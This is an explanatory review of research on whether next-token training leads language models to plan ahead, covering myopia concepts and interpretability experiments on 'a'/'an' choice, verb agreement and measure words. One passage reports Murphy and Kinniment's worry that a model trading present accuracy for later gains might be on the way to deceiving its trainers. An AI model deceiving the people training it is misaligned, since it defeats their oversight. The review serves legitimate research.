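# Does next-token training teach language models to plan a few words ahead?

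## What next-token training rewards, and what counts as planning

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the program gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow in a huge body of existing text. This process is called next-token training, and a model trained only this way is called a base model. The program can also write text by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

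That description mentions only the next word. But people choose early words to suit later ones, so a program that predicts what people write may do better if it anticipates those later words. Whether next-token training teaches models to plan depends partly on what the training rewards and partly on what a model would have to do internally for it to count as planning.

### The training objective

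Take the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" and suppose that each word is one token. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole sentence into one factor per token, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(The capital of Texas is Austin) = P(The) × P(capital | The) × P(of | The capital) × P(Texas | The capital of) × P(is | The capital of Texas) × P(Austin | The capital of Texas is)

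The chain rule of probability holds exactly for any text. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that, as a result, every distribution over texts has some next-token predictor that reproduces it perfectly. This includes distributions of carefully planned texts, so predicting one token at a time does not, in principle, prevent a model from planning ahead.

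Training scores the model by its cross-entropy loss, which at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In a made-up example, if the next token is "Austin", a model that gives it a probability of 0.8 has a loss of about 0.22, and one that gives it 0.05 has a loss of about 3.0. "Texas" is hard to guess after "The capital of", so even a good model might give it 0.02, for a loss of about 3.9. Training adds up these losses over all positions and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the total.

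There is a sense in which the correct answer to this exercise already contains the future. Suppose that only three sentences in the world begin with "The capital of Texas": 54% of the time the text goes on "is Austin", 36% of the time "is large", and 10% of the time "lies inland". The correct probability for "is" is then 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.90, a sum over everything that could follow it. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, make this precise. They write the score that an ideal predictor gives to a candidate token y after the text s as

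q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

where r is a local score for the token itself and V sums up the value of all the ways the text could continue from there. V at one position depends on the scores at the next, which contain their own V, and so on to the end of the text. The paper proves that minimising next-token loss leads to the same optimum as fitting a model that scores whole texts at once. Blondel and colleagues also checked the result on synthetic models small enough to sum over every possible text, and the two kinds of model reached the same minimum.

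The proof assumes a model that can represent any function, and it does not establish whether training finds the optimum. Converting whole-text scores into next-token scores explicitly takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the text, so a real model has to approximate V from the words so far. The optimum also determines only the probabilities, and reveals little about how a model computes them. In the three-sentence world, a model could learn just by counting that "is" follows "The capital of Texas" nine times in ten, without anticipating "Austin".

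### Training and writing differ

During training, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing. If the model puts most of its probability on "Houston" after "The capital of Texas is", it incurs a high loss at that position, but the next prediction still starts from "The capital of Texas is Austin".

When a model writes, nothing corrects the tokens it has already chosen. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe how the model produces a distribution over next tokens, samples one, and adds it to the context for the next prediction. A model that works this way is autoregressive. If it samples "Houston", every later word has to continue a text that contains "Houston".

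Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that much of the debate about planning confuses these two settings. Critics often point out that small errors compound when a model generates text. With a 1% chance of a wrong token at each step, a 200-token answer has a better than 86% chance of containing at least one mistake. Such a model may still have learned a nearly perfect next-token predictor, and an outer program that checks its work and backtracks might recover a good answer. The more serious worry is that teacher forcing fails to teach the right predictor in the first place, which Bachmann and Nagarajan show can happen on certain path-finding puzzles.

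### Looking inside a model

Nearly all the models at issue are transformers. For each token in the text, a transformer computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, and revises it through a stack of layers. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes a layer as a read followed by a compute. In the read, attention brings in information from the hidden states at earlier positions. In the compute, a small network processes the result. At "is", the model can therefore use what it computed at "Texas" but nothing from "Austin", which comes later. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

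An ordinary transformer makes one pass through its layers for each token, however hard the token is to predict. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) try to relax this limit by letting a model run several extra internal steps before it outputs a token. An ordinary transformer can spend more computation on a hard token only by starting early and storing partial results at earlier positions for attention to retrieve.

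Researchers study hidden states using probes, features and interventions. A probe is a small separate model trained to read a particular piece of information, such as the word three places ahead, from the hidden states. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that is active for one recognisable concept, such as accountants. Single units in a raw network usually respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train an auxiliary network to re-express the model's activity as a few active features at a time. In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state or feature while the model runs, by zeroing it, amplifying it or swapping in its value from another text, and then look at what the model writes. Strengthening or weakening a feature this way is called steering.

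Such tools are necessary because the training objective does not describe the mechanisms that training produces. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the objective to natural selection, which favoured reproduction and produced people who do arithmetic without thinking about reproduction. Its best example is a study of how Anthropic's model Claude predicts line breaks. The model tracks its position in the line along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating that curve, which would be hard to guess from the loss function. A model trained on a one-token objective may therefore still plan internally, but an incentive to plan is not evidence enough that any given model has learned to.

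### Three incentives that look alike

People who say that a model "thinks ahead" can mean three things. The model may infer a later word to improve its current prediction, store information that will help with later predictions, or choose a token because it will make the text after it easier to write. In 2023, writers on AI alignment distinguished three corresponding senses in which a model could be myopic, or short-sighted.

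A model has *cognitive myopia* if its computation takes no account of the future. Next-token training discourages this whenever the next token depends on later ones. The standard example is the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the word that follows. Chess transcripts are another example, because working out how the opponent would reply, and what would come after that, helps predict a strong player's next move. In both cases, looking ahead is rewarded immediately because it lowers the loss on the current token.

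*Value myopia* means optimizing only the accuracy of the present prediction. Training also discourages this, but in a different way. The total loss covers every position, and later positions read earlier hidden states, so training reinforces computation at "Texas" that improves the prediction of "Austin" two tokens later. Wu and colleagues say a model is pre-caching when it computes information that doesn't help with the present token in order to improve later predictions. They use "breadcrumbs" for information that the model needed anyway and that happens to help at later positions, so only pre-caching requires a separate incentive.

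Pre-caching can make next-token predictions worse, but only because a model has a limited number of layers and its hidden states have limited room. When the next token is easy to predict, the model can use spare capacity to prepare for later tokens. When the next token and later ones are all hard to predict, training may make the model slightly worse at predicting the next token in exchange for better predictions later.

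A model is *consequence-blind* if the probability it gives a token doesn't depend on what writing that token would lead to. Ordinary next-token training doesn't reward a model for taking those consequences into account, because it uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of an existing text and its predictions don't change that text.

In the three-sentence world, 60% of texts continue "The capital of Texas is" with "Austin" and 40% with "large". Suppose "Austin" always leads into a difficult passage that adds 5 to any model's loss, while "large" leads straight to a full stop that adds nothing. A model that gives the correct probabilities has an average loss of 0.67 at this position and 3 afterwards (60% of 5), or 3.67 in total. If a model instead put 99% of its probability on "large" to avoid the difficult passage, its loss at this position would rise to 2.77. Its later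 loss would stay at 3, because 60% of the texts would still continue with "Austin" and the difficult passage. The total would be 5.77, so training would push the model back towards the correct probabilities. Favouring "large" would help only if the model's own choice determined what came next, as it does when fine-tuning scores a model on text it has written itself. The later loss would then fall to 0.05.

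Next-token training therefore rewards base models for inferring later words and storing information that helps predict them, but it doesn't directly reward steering the text towards passages that are easier to predict. A model could still, in principle, learn to choose tokens for their consequences without being rewarded for it, because incentives don't guarantee what training produces. Also, a growing share of online text comes from language models. That text is as fixed as the rest of the data during any one training step, but when a model learns from text resembling its own output, its training data is no longer fully independent of how it behaves.

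A model that doesn't choose tokens for their consequences can still write sentences whose early words suit the later ones. The person who wrote the training text chose the early words with the later ones in mind, and a model that predicts that person well will favour the same words. Its output looks exactly as if it had chosen tokens for their consequences, even though training rewarded it for matching the writer token by token.

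### What counts as planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if a single internal representation of a later word meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to write that word at least two tokens later, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to write a context in which the word fits, which they call backward planning. They reject the loosest definition, which would count any model whose hidden states contain information about later words.

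"The capital of Texas is Austin" satisfies the first condition and probably fails the second. At "Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which is forward planning. But "is" would come next whether or not the model knew the capital, so the representation of Austin almost certainly plays no part in producing it.

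Backward planning reflects the incentive to improve the present prediction, because the model uses a later word it anticipates to help predict an earlier one. Storage alone should produce forward planning without backward planning, whether the stored information is pre-cached or a breadcrumb.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, give a similar definition that a program can check. First, the future word must be among those a feature most directly promotes. Second, suppressing that feature at an early position must change the next token, change at least one token between there and the future word, and remove the future word from the output. If suppression works only immediately before the word appears, they label the case improvisation. They exclude cases where the future word already occurs in the prompt, since the model may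 simply be using that earlier occurrence, and cases where suppression turns the output into nonsense.

The two definitions mostly agree, and the early representation of Austin doesn't count as planning under either. Nainani and colleagues' procedure would discard it at the first step, which keeps only features that contribute to the very next token. The definitions differ on the words leading up to the planned word. Nainani and colleagues require those words to change under an intervention, while Hanna and Ameisen require them to fit the planned word. The second requirement is closer to what people mean by a plan, because an intervention can disturb a sentence without showing that the model was preparing for a later word. It is also harder to measure, because most phrases fit many different words.

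Both definitions require interventions because regular text can let a probe predict later tokens even when the model hasn't planned them. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate this with a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on the hidden state at 6 could very likely predict 8, 10 and 12, but the model needs only to add two to the last number at each step. A probe that can read the current number can learn to add six to it and get 12. Likewise, the output of a model that writes one token forever is perfectly predictable, though the model has no goal.

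What a probe can read and what a model uses also differ in practice. Hanna and Ameisen repeated an earlier experiment in which models saw the first sentence of a children's story and had to add a sentence introducing a new animal. Before the model had written anything, a probe on Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, could pick out which of four common animals was coming, with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 at nearly every layer. The researchers then replaced the hidden states at the last position of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If those states held the decision, the new animal should have appeared. It did so less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and in most cases the original animal didn't change. The swap left earlier positions alone, so a decision stored there could have survived it. Even so, the information the probe found mostly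 didn't determine which animal appeared. The surrounding words didn't prepare for a particular animal either. One continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many animals.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same split with rhymes. In three families of open models, probes at the end of a couplet's first line could read information about the coming rhyme, more clearly in larger models. Ma and Rui then swapped the hidden states at that position and found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them for its choice of rhyme.

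## Choosing "a" or "an": the argument and the first tests

English uses "a" before a consonant sound ("a banana", "a university") and "an" before a vowel sound ("an apple", "an hour"). A model therefore has to choose the article before it writes the word whose sound determines the choice.

The argument that choosing between "a" and "an" teaches models to plan ahead appeared in late 2022, in the comments under an online post by Evan Murphy and Megan Kinniment. The post asked whether language models are myopic, and held that next-token training gives them "no obvious incentives" to be anything else. One commenter disagreed. He argued that people write with plans and intentions, so their early words depend on their later ones. A model that never inferred later words would repeatedly start sentences that it couldn't finish grammatically. His simple example was the choice between "a" and "an",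 which depends only on the next word. A model with no idea what that word will be can only guess from how common each article is. It would make avoidable errors throughout its training data, and training would push it to stop making them.

### What the coming word is worth

Suppose that the text so far, s, is about to continue with an article. The probability that the article is "an" is a sum over every word w that might come after it:

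P(an | s) = Σ_w P(w | s) × P(an | w)

P(w | s) is the probability that w follows the article, and P(an | w) is how often writers put "an" before w. The second number is close to 1 for "apple" and close to 0 for "banana".

Suppose the text is describing a tiger, and the word after the article will be "tiger" with probability 0.80, "Bengal" with 0.10, "Indian" with 0.06 and "orange" with 0.04. Only the last two take "an", so the correct probability for "an" is 0.10. To get this right, the model needs only a rough idea of the candidates and whether each takes "a" or "an". It doesn't have to settle on one of them. That makes article choice an unusually easy case of looking ahead, so success at it is weak evidence that a model could plan a whole sentence.

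Ignoring the next word raises a model's loss when it chooses between "a" and "an". Suppose that 20% of articles are "an". A model that always gives "an" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61 when the article is "an" and 0.22 when it is "a", for an average of 0.50 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that infers the next word well enough to be 95% sure of the article, and is right 95% of the time, has a loss of 0.05 when it is right and 3.00 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.20 nats. The second model's accuracy is consistent with 20% of articles being "an" if it favours "an" for one article in six and "a" for the rest.

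The better model's loss is 0.30 nats lower per article, and the cruder model can't make up the difference later. Both models have the article as input when they predict the next word, and the cruder one has no advantage there. Articles are also very common, so the difference recurs throughout the training data.

### The zoo prompts

The commenter tried his idea on GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had released in 2020. He managed only a few prompts, because OpenAI's servers were overloaded with people trying the new ChatGPT.

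One prompt described a fierce orange predator from India in a zoo and ended with "The animal in the cage is". GPT-3 gave "a" a higher probability than "an", which fits "tiger" but is weak evidence because "a" is the more common article anyway. GPT-3 gave "an" a low probability, but when the commenter added "an" to the prompt himself, it continued with "Indian tiger".

Because of that escape, correct grammar is weak evidence of looking ahead. A model could pick "a" or "an" according to how common each one is, then find a word to fit. Its English would be correct, but it would use phrases like "an Indian tiger" unusually often. The useful evidence is the probability that a model gives each article before either one appears.

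The other prompt described a clever orange ape from Indonesia. The commenter expected about 95% for "a" if GPT-3 was using base rates, and about 95% for "an" if it had inferred "orangutan". Instead, GPT-3 gave about 55% to "a" and 45% to "an", and went on to write "orangutan" after either article.

He attributed this to disagreement among writers, since "a orangutan" appears even in National Geographic and Wikipedia. In terms of the sum above, P(an | orangutan) might be closer to a half than to 1, and GPT-3's split would then roughly match its training text. He didn't count how often each form occurs, though, so this explanation is untested. GPT-3 may instead have given some probability to other animals, or favoured "a" because it is the more common article. Still, 45% is far above the base rate for "an", so something in the prompt had raised it.

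The model may have predicted "an" without inferring that the animal was an orangutan. The commenter admitted that he had changed a lot of the wording between the two prompts, and a phrase like "clever great ape" might simply tend to come before "an" in the training text. He suggested a cleaner test, in which one arbitrary token at the start of the prompt would indicate whether the final word should begin with a vowel, and everything else would stay the same.

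### Two meanings of "myopic"

The post agreed that GPT-3 seemed to be inferring later words but denied that this made it non-myopic. Murphy and Kinniment had defined a myopic model as one that produces each token using whatever it has learned in order to minimise the loss on that token alone. A non-myopic model can accept a higher loss on the next token to get a lower loss over several tokens. Inferring "orangutan" improves the prediction of "an", which is the very next token. Nothing in the zoo prompts suggested that GPT-3 would give up accuracy on "an" to do better on "orangutan".

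Their post gave an example of what would count as evidence. In it, the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training data. Once, it is followed by a strange string of symbols and then a long run of the letter "a", which is very easy to predict. If a model given "this" wrote the strange string, it would apparently be steering towards text it could predict well. Murphy and Kinniment would have been surprised to see this in GPT-3, but they expected something like it from models fine-tuned on whole completions. They cared because they thought a model able to trade present accuracy for later gains might be on the way to deceiving the people training it.

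The two sides were answering different questions. The commenter was arguing against cognitive myopia, on the grounds that the computation behind "an" has to take the next word into account. Murphy and Kinniment were asking whether a model would make a worse prediction now to improve later ones, and their example with the strange string is about choosing tokens for their consequences. The article argument succeeds against cognitive myopia but doesn't address Murphy and Kinniment's question. It isn't evidence of pre-caching either. A model that infers "orangutan" to choose the article may well reuse the inference one token later, but the inference would then be a breadcrumb, because the model already needed it for the article.

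But Murphy and Kinniment's definition of non-myopia also includes pre-caching that makes predictions of the present token somewhat less accurate. Next-token training can reward such pre-caching, so the claim of "no obvious incentives" is too strong.

### The "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

In early 2023 Joseph Miller and Clement Neo spent a 48-hour hackathon looking for the mechanism inside GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. They struggled to find a prompt that made "an" the most likely next token, and they gave up on the smallest version of GPT-2 and moved to GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. The prompt that worked was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". Its first sentence makes an article likely at the end of the second, and GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%.

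To find out which parts of the model were responsible, they used activation patching. They changed "apple" to "lemon", which made the model favour "a". Then they reran the lemon prompt, each time restoring one piece of activity from the apple run, and measured how much of the original lead of "an" over "a" came back.

Around layer 26 of 36, attention seemed to bring information about the apple to the position of "picked", where the model makes its prediction. The small network that processes what attention has gathered also mattered a great deal at layer 31. Restoring a single neuron there, number 892, brought back 50% of the lead, and restoring that layer's whole small network brought back 49%.

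The neuron's output weights line up closely with the vector for "an", so the neuron directly raises the probability of "an" when it is active. Miller and Neo also ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The relationship was noisy, and a few other neurons also had output weights that lined up with the vector for "an".

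In that text, "an" occurred 12,000 times, but GPT-2 Large made it the top prediction only about 1,500 times. Miller and Neo concluded that the model under-predicts "an", perhaps because smaller models default to the more common "a". The counts don't establish this, because even a perfectly calibrated model would rank "an" first much less often than it appears. Before most occurrences of "an", it isn't clear that an article is coming.

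A reader asked whether the researchers had picked articles because the result was so tidy. They replied that articles were the first thing they had looked at. Other tokens were often messier. For instance, a neuron that seemed to be for "though" also promoted "however".

Miller and Neo said they hadn't fully answered their question. The neuron promotes "an" whatever the next word is, so it can't be the model's representation of "apple". It is the last step of a process, and they didn't trace the earlier steps, including the most important one here, where the model gets from an apple to a vowel sound. The prompt also contained the word "apple", which GPT-2 could have used, so the case wouldn't count as planning under Nainani and colleagues' definition.

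### What activates such neurons

A year later, in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied which attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, activate what they call next-token neurons. These are neurons in late layers whose output weights match the vector for one particular token.

For each neuron, they collected the 20 texts that activated it most and calculated how much each head contributed to the activation. Many heads helped to activate a neuron in some of its texts but not in others. The researchers gave GPT-4 both groups of texts, asked it to describe the difference, then checked whether its description predicted the head's behaviour on new texts. One head, for example, helped to activate a neuron for "as" after phrases like "as early" and "as high", but not after "such".

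Few of the descriptions worked that well. In GPT-2 Large they scored 0.575 on average, compared with 0.558 for descriptions of randomly chosen late neurons and about 0.5 for guessing. When the researchers switched off a head, the probability of its token fell more in the texts where the head had been active, as expected, but the changes were small. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads may do the same job or compensate when one is missing.

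Their worked examples don't include "an", and the heads in them respond to earlier words. "As early" leads to "as", and "come and" leads to "go". A model can make these predictions without looking ahead. If it chose articles the same way, the training pressure the commenter describes would be real, but the model would have met it without looking ahead.

### Could word statistics be enough?

On this rival account, a model doesn't represent any upcoming noun. It learns that "an" is likely after "apple tree and picked", just as it learns that "go" is likely after "come and". The arithmetic doesn't rule this out, because a model could beat the base rate by learning the sum for each kind of text without working out its terms.

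One way to separate the two accounts is to use a noun that has never appeared with either article. Linguists have tested children with made-up words since 1958, when Jean Berko asked them for the plurals of words such as "wug". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, built a version of this test for language models.

They started with embeddings, the vectors that a model stores for the tokens in its vocabulary. They trained a simple classifier to tell words that start with a vowel sound from words that start with a consonant sound, using words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". They then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It got 41 of 41 right in a small Llama model, 39 of 41 in a Qwen model and 49 of 50 in a Gemma model. So the embeddings contain a single direction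 that separates words taking "an" from words taking "a", and it doesn't just track the first letter.

Next, Kim and Lee invented 500 nouns by generating random vectors with the same overall statistics as real words. They could set each noun's position along this direction without changing anything else about it. They put each noun into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___" and had the model translate it into English. Chinese has no equivalent of the choice between "a" and "an". The model wrote "a" for nearly all the nouns when they were given a typical consonant value, and "an" for most of them when they were given a typical vowel value.

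The rest of the prompt was identical in both cases, and none of the nouns had occurred in training, so statistics about surrounding words can't explain the switch. The models must have learned something general about which words take "an". It is less clear whether they learned about sound. When Kim and Lee asked the models directly whether an invented noun began with a vowel sound, moving the noun along the same direction had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers.

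This test has the same weakness as the apple prompt, because the noun is already in the text. Kim and Lee therefore also used ordinary Wikipedia sentences, training a probe to predict the word after the article from the model's hidden state just before the article. They kept only sentences in which the model's own top guesses for the article and the next word were both right, so the text was predictable. In the late layers, the right word was among the probe's top five guesses about 90% of the time, well above the rate for randomly chosen positions.

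They then ran the probe's mapping in reverse to find the direction in that earlier hidden state that corresponded to a vowel sound in the coming word. Pushing the state along that direction changed the article in 84–90% of cases at the best layers. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the figure was 86%.

This seems to be strong evidence that the expected word's sound determines the article, but the result has another possible explanation. The effect appears only in the last few layers, where the model may already have chosen the article. When the model is about to produce "an", the word after it usually starts with a vowel sound, so the probe could have learned to associate that state with vowel sounds. Reversing the probe might then recover a direction that represents "an" itself, and shifting the state along that direction would change the article whatever noun the model expected. Kim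 and Lee acknowledge that their probe doesn't identify the model's exact computation.

Intervening before the model starts its answer avoids part of this problem. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, wrote questions that hint at a noun without containing it. They used pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", where one takes "an" and the other "a". For each noun, they averaged a model's hidden states near the end of the questions about it, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference at a single position in a new question steered the model towards the other noun in the pair.

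Steering made the other noun appear more often, and the articles shifted to match. Steering away from "eye" and towards "heart" produced fewer answers with "an" and more with "a". The articles moved in the expected direction in all 23 models, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Many were base models, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. The noun was harder to change. When a question strongly suggested one answer, steering produced the other noun much less often than questions written for that noun did. Maar and colleagues think the models spread the plan over several positions and layers, so changing one alters only part of the plan.

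This result is also hard to explain by word statistics, since the article changed while the question's wording stayed the same. But every "eye" question calls for "an" and every "heart" question calls for "a", so the difference between the averages could reflect the article as well as the noun. To tell whether the noun's representation produces the article, researchers have to trace the connections between them, as Hanna and Ameisen did in the Qwen-3 family of open models.

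## Articles, verbs and measure words in Qwen-3 models

Qwen-3 is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hanna and Ameisen studied five of them, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, to find out whether a model's representation of a coming word determines the grammar of the word before it. They also scored the answers of a 32-billion-parameter version, but their tools for looking inside a model didn't cover it. Alibaba had fine-tuned all six models to follow instructions, though the base versions showed much the same trend for articles.

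### The tasks

Each prompt leads a model towards one particular word, and the word just before it has to agree with it.

| Task | Example prompt | Expected answer | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English article | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | 458 (353 "a", 105 "an") |
| English verb | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | 360 |
| Spanish article | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo (the octopus) | 411 (223 "el", 188 "la") |
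| Chinese measure word | (in Chinese) She heard singing from the cage, and inside was one | 只, the measure word for birds, then "bird" | 10 |

The English article prompts describe 108 professions and 350 other concrete nouns. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the descriptions, and the researchers removed or rewrote the vague ones. They put a completed example from the same set, such as one about a biologist, before each description because the models otherwise tended to continue with something other than an article.

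The verb prompts require a small subtraction, and "is" is correct only when one animal remains. The numbers run from 1 to 9, and the animals come from a list of ten. If the prompts combine every possible pair of numbers with every animal, there are exactly 360 prompts, and "is" is correct in 80 of them.

Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as in the English "one loaf of bread". The noun determines the measure word. For example, cattle take 头 ("head") and trees take 棵. The test set is small because the researchers knew little Chinese.

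### Recall by model size

Hanna and Ameisen report recall separately for each article because a model that always answered "a" would be right on 77% of the article prompts. Recall for "an" is the share of the 105 prompts where "an" is correct on which the model predicts "an".

All five models had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The two smallest always chose "a", so their recall for "an" was zero. Recall for "an" then rose steadily with size, but only the 14-billion-parameter model got above 0.8.

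On the verb task, models succeeded at a smaller size. All of them did well on "are", the more common answer. On "is", the two smallest failed, the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and models with 8 billion or more parameters got every prompt right.

Small models can choose "an" correctly in some contexts. Kim and Lee collected 50,000 Wikipedia passages per model in which the model correctly ranked "an" first, and one of their models had only a billion parameters. Many of those passages may contain stock phrases such as "an American", which a model can complete with little computation. Hanna and Ameisen's prompts are harder because the model has to work out a noun from a description before it can choose the article.

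The prompts also help to explain why Maar and colleagues could shift the articles of models with as few as a billion parameters. They kept only questions that at least two of three small models had answered correctly, and they began each prompt with two sample answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", so that both articles appeared in it. Hanna and Ameisen's prompts contained only one example, and in about three-quarters of them the example used "a". Small models weren't simply copying it, since they answered "a" even after an example with "an", but they had fewer examples to work from. Maar and colleagues also measured whether steering changed how often each article appeared, which can happen even in a model that often gets the article wrong.

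### From "accountant" to "an"

Miller and Neo found a neuron in GPT-2 Large that promotes "an", but didn't trace what activates it. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to trace the earlier steps.

A transcoder is an auxiliary network that stands in for the small processing network in one layer of a transformer. It learns to produce the same output from the same input, but through a much larger set of units, nearly all of which are zero on any given text. If h is the vector that enters the small network, the transcoder computes

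z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

where f turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b so that the output is accurate while few entries of z are active. Each entry of z is a feature, and the Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 of them per layer. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the tokens it promotes.

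Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders' features were at least as easy to interpret as those from sparse autoencoders, which re-express the activity at a single point in the model. A transcoder instead connects what goes into a layer's network with what comes out, so researchers can follow an influence from one layer to the next.

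Ameisen and other researchers at Anthropic turned this into a method for mapping a model's computation on one prompt, which they published in 2025 as *Circuit Tracing*. Hanna and Ameisen's version has four steps:

1. Replace each layer's small network with its transcoder, and add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong on this prompt. The new model then gives exactly the same output as the original.
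2. Fix the attention pattern, meaning how strongly each position reads from each earlier one, and the factors that rescale the hidden states. The input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the transcoders' errors.
3. Start from the most likely next tokens and work backwards, calculating each contribution.
4. Discard the features and connections that matter least, then group similar features and label them by hand.

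The result is a feature circuit, a diagram of which features activate which others. Suppose a feature for accountants has an activation of 10, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the input of a feature that promotes "an". The connection between them then has a weight of 3. Setting the accountant feature to zero would lower that input by 3, and multiplying it by five would raise the input by 12.

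In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting are active at "is", the last word of the accountant prompt, although "accountant" hasn't appeared yet. They activate features that promote the word's opening letters, which the researchers labelled *say "acc"*. Both groups feed into features labelled *say "an"*, which raise the probability of "an". The verb circuits look similar. When one animal is left, features for the number 1 activate features that promote "is".

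The accounting features represent accountants wherever the subject comes up, so they don't seem to be specialised for planning. They are part of a plan here because they are active before the model produces the word and influence the choice of article.

These diagrams are incomplete. Because step 2 fixes the attention pattern, they leave out any effect a feature has on that pattern. The transcoders' errors, which nobody can label, also carry some of the computation. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released software for making such diagrams, describes them as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Hanna and Ameisen therefore tested the features by changing them in the original model.

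### Removing and boosting the planned word

To do this for hundreds of prompts, Hanna and Ameisen used a program to find the relevant features. It selected features that were active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word (or the start of it) or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most strongly.

They first set these features to zero on prompts that a model had answered correctly. The probability of the correct article fell on "an" prompts. They then multiplied the features by five on prompts that the model had got wrong. The probability of "an" rose sharply where "an" was correct, with slightly larger gains in larger models. Neither change had much effect on "a" prompts.

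Changing this many features might disrupt a model regardless of what they represent. As a control, the researchers picked the same number of active features at random. Setting these to zero occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them by five didn't improve the answers. The improvement from multiplying the original features is therefore stronger evidence than the harm from zeroing them, because a random change can easily damage a model but is unlikely to correct its grammar.

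The verb task gave similar results, again only for the rarer form, "is". Removing the features for the planned number made "is" less likely, and boosting them made it more likely. No model got "are" wrong, so there were no failures to correct, and the "are" prompts had fewer such features.

The effects are concentrated in the rarer form partly because a model favors the more common form by default. Suppose that a model gives "a" 80% and "an" 20% when it has no information about the next word, and that the features for the planned word multiply the odds of the correct article by 20. On an "an" prompt, they raise the odds from 1 to 4 to 5 to 1, which is a probability of 83%. Removing them lowers it to 20%, and the model gets the article wrong. On an "a" prompt, the features raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 80 to 1, or 99%. Removing them leaves 80%, and the model still answers "a". The same 20-fold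 change in the odds therefore lowers the probability of the correct article by 63 percentage points on the "an" prompt and 19 on the "a" prompt. With a stronger default, the drop on "a" prompts would be even smaller.

Some evidence also suggests that the features contribute less to predicting "a". Hanna and Ameisen calculated how much of the total influence on the output passed through the features for the planned word. On "an" prompts, this share was higher when the model answered correctly, but on "a" prompts it was slightly lower when the model answered correctly, although about as many of these features were active. The share was never large, probably because much of the circuit helps determine that some article is needed.

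Kim and Lee found a related asymmetry in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which was easier to steer towards its default article, "a", than away from it. Steering changed "an" to "a" in 92.5% of cases and "a" to "an" in 79.7%.

The case for planning in these experiments depends on the 105 "an" prompts and the "is" prompts, because a model can get the common forms right by default.

### Whether small models lack the answer

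A small model might fail to write "an" because it can't identify someone who handles financial records as an accountant. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the article or verb and recorded what each model wrote next.

On the verb task, every model always gave the right number after the right verb. The smaller models were almost as accurate at giving the number after the wrong verb, and wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain why they chose the wrong verb.

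The results of the article task are less clear. After the correct article, models with more than 4 billion parameters wrote the expected noun over 80% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. But the correct article helps identify the noun, since "an" rules out most nouns. After the wrong article, even the best models wrote the expected noun only 30–40% of the time. Some of the small models' errors may therefore come from failing to identify the noun, but that is unlikely to explain why they never chose "an".

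The test measures what a model can work out once the verb or article is in place, but the model needs that information one token earlier, when it chooses the verb or article. A model that writes "there are 1 dog" may not have worked out the 1 until after it had written "are".

The number of active features suggests that something like this happens with articles. At the end of "an" prompts, the two smallest models seldom had any active features for the planned noun. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had many when they answered correctly and noticeably fewer when they didn't. The 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases. So small models often seem able to produce the noun when it is due without representing it one token earlier.

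Hanna and Ameisen call the circuits of the two middle-sized models "nascent". Such a circuit could fail because the features for the noun aren't active enough, or because nothing connects them to the features for "an". The boosting experiment supports the first explanation, because multiplying the noun's features by five made "an" more likely in these models too. At least some of the connections must therefore already exist.

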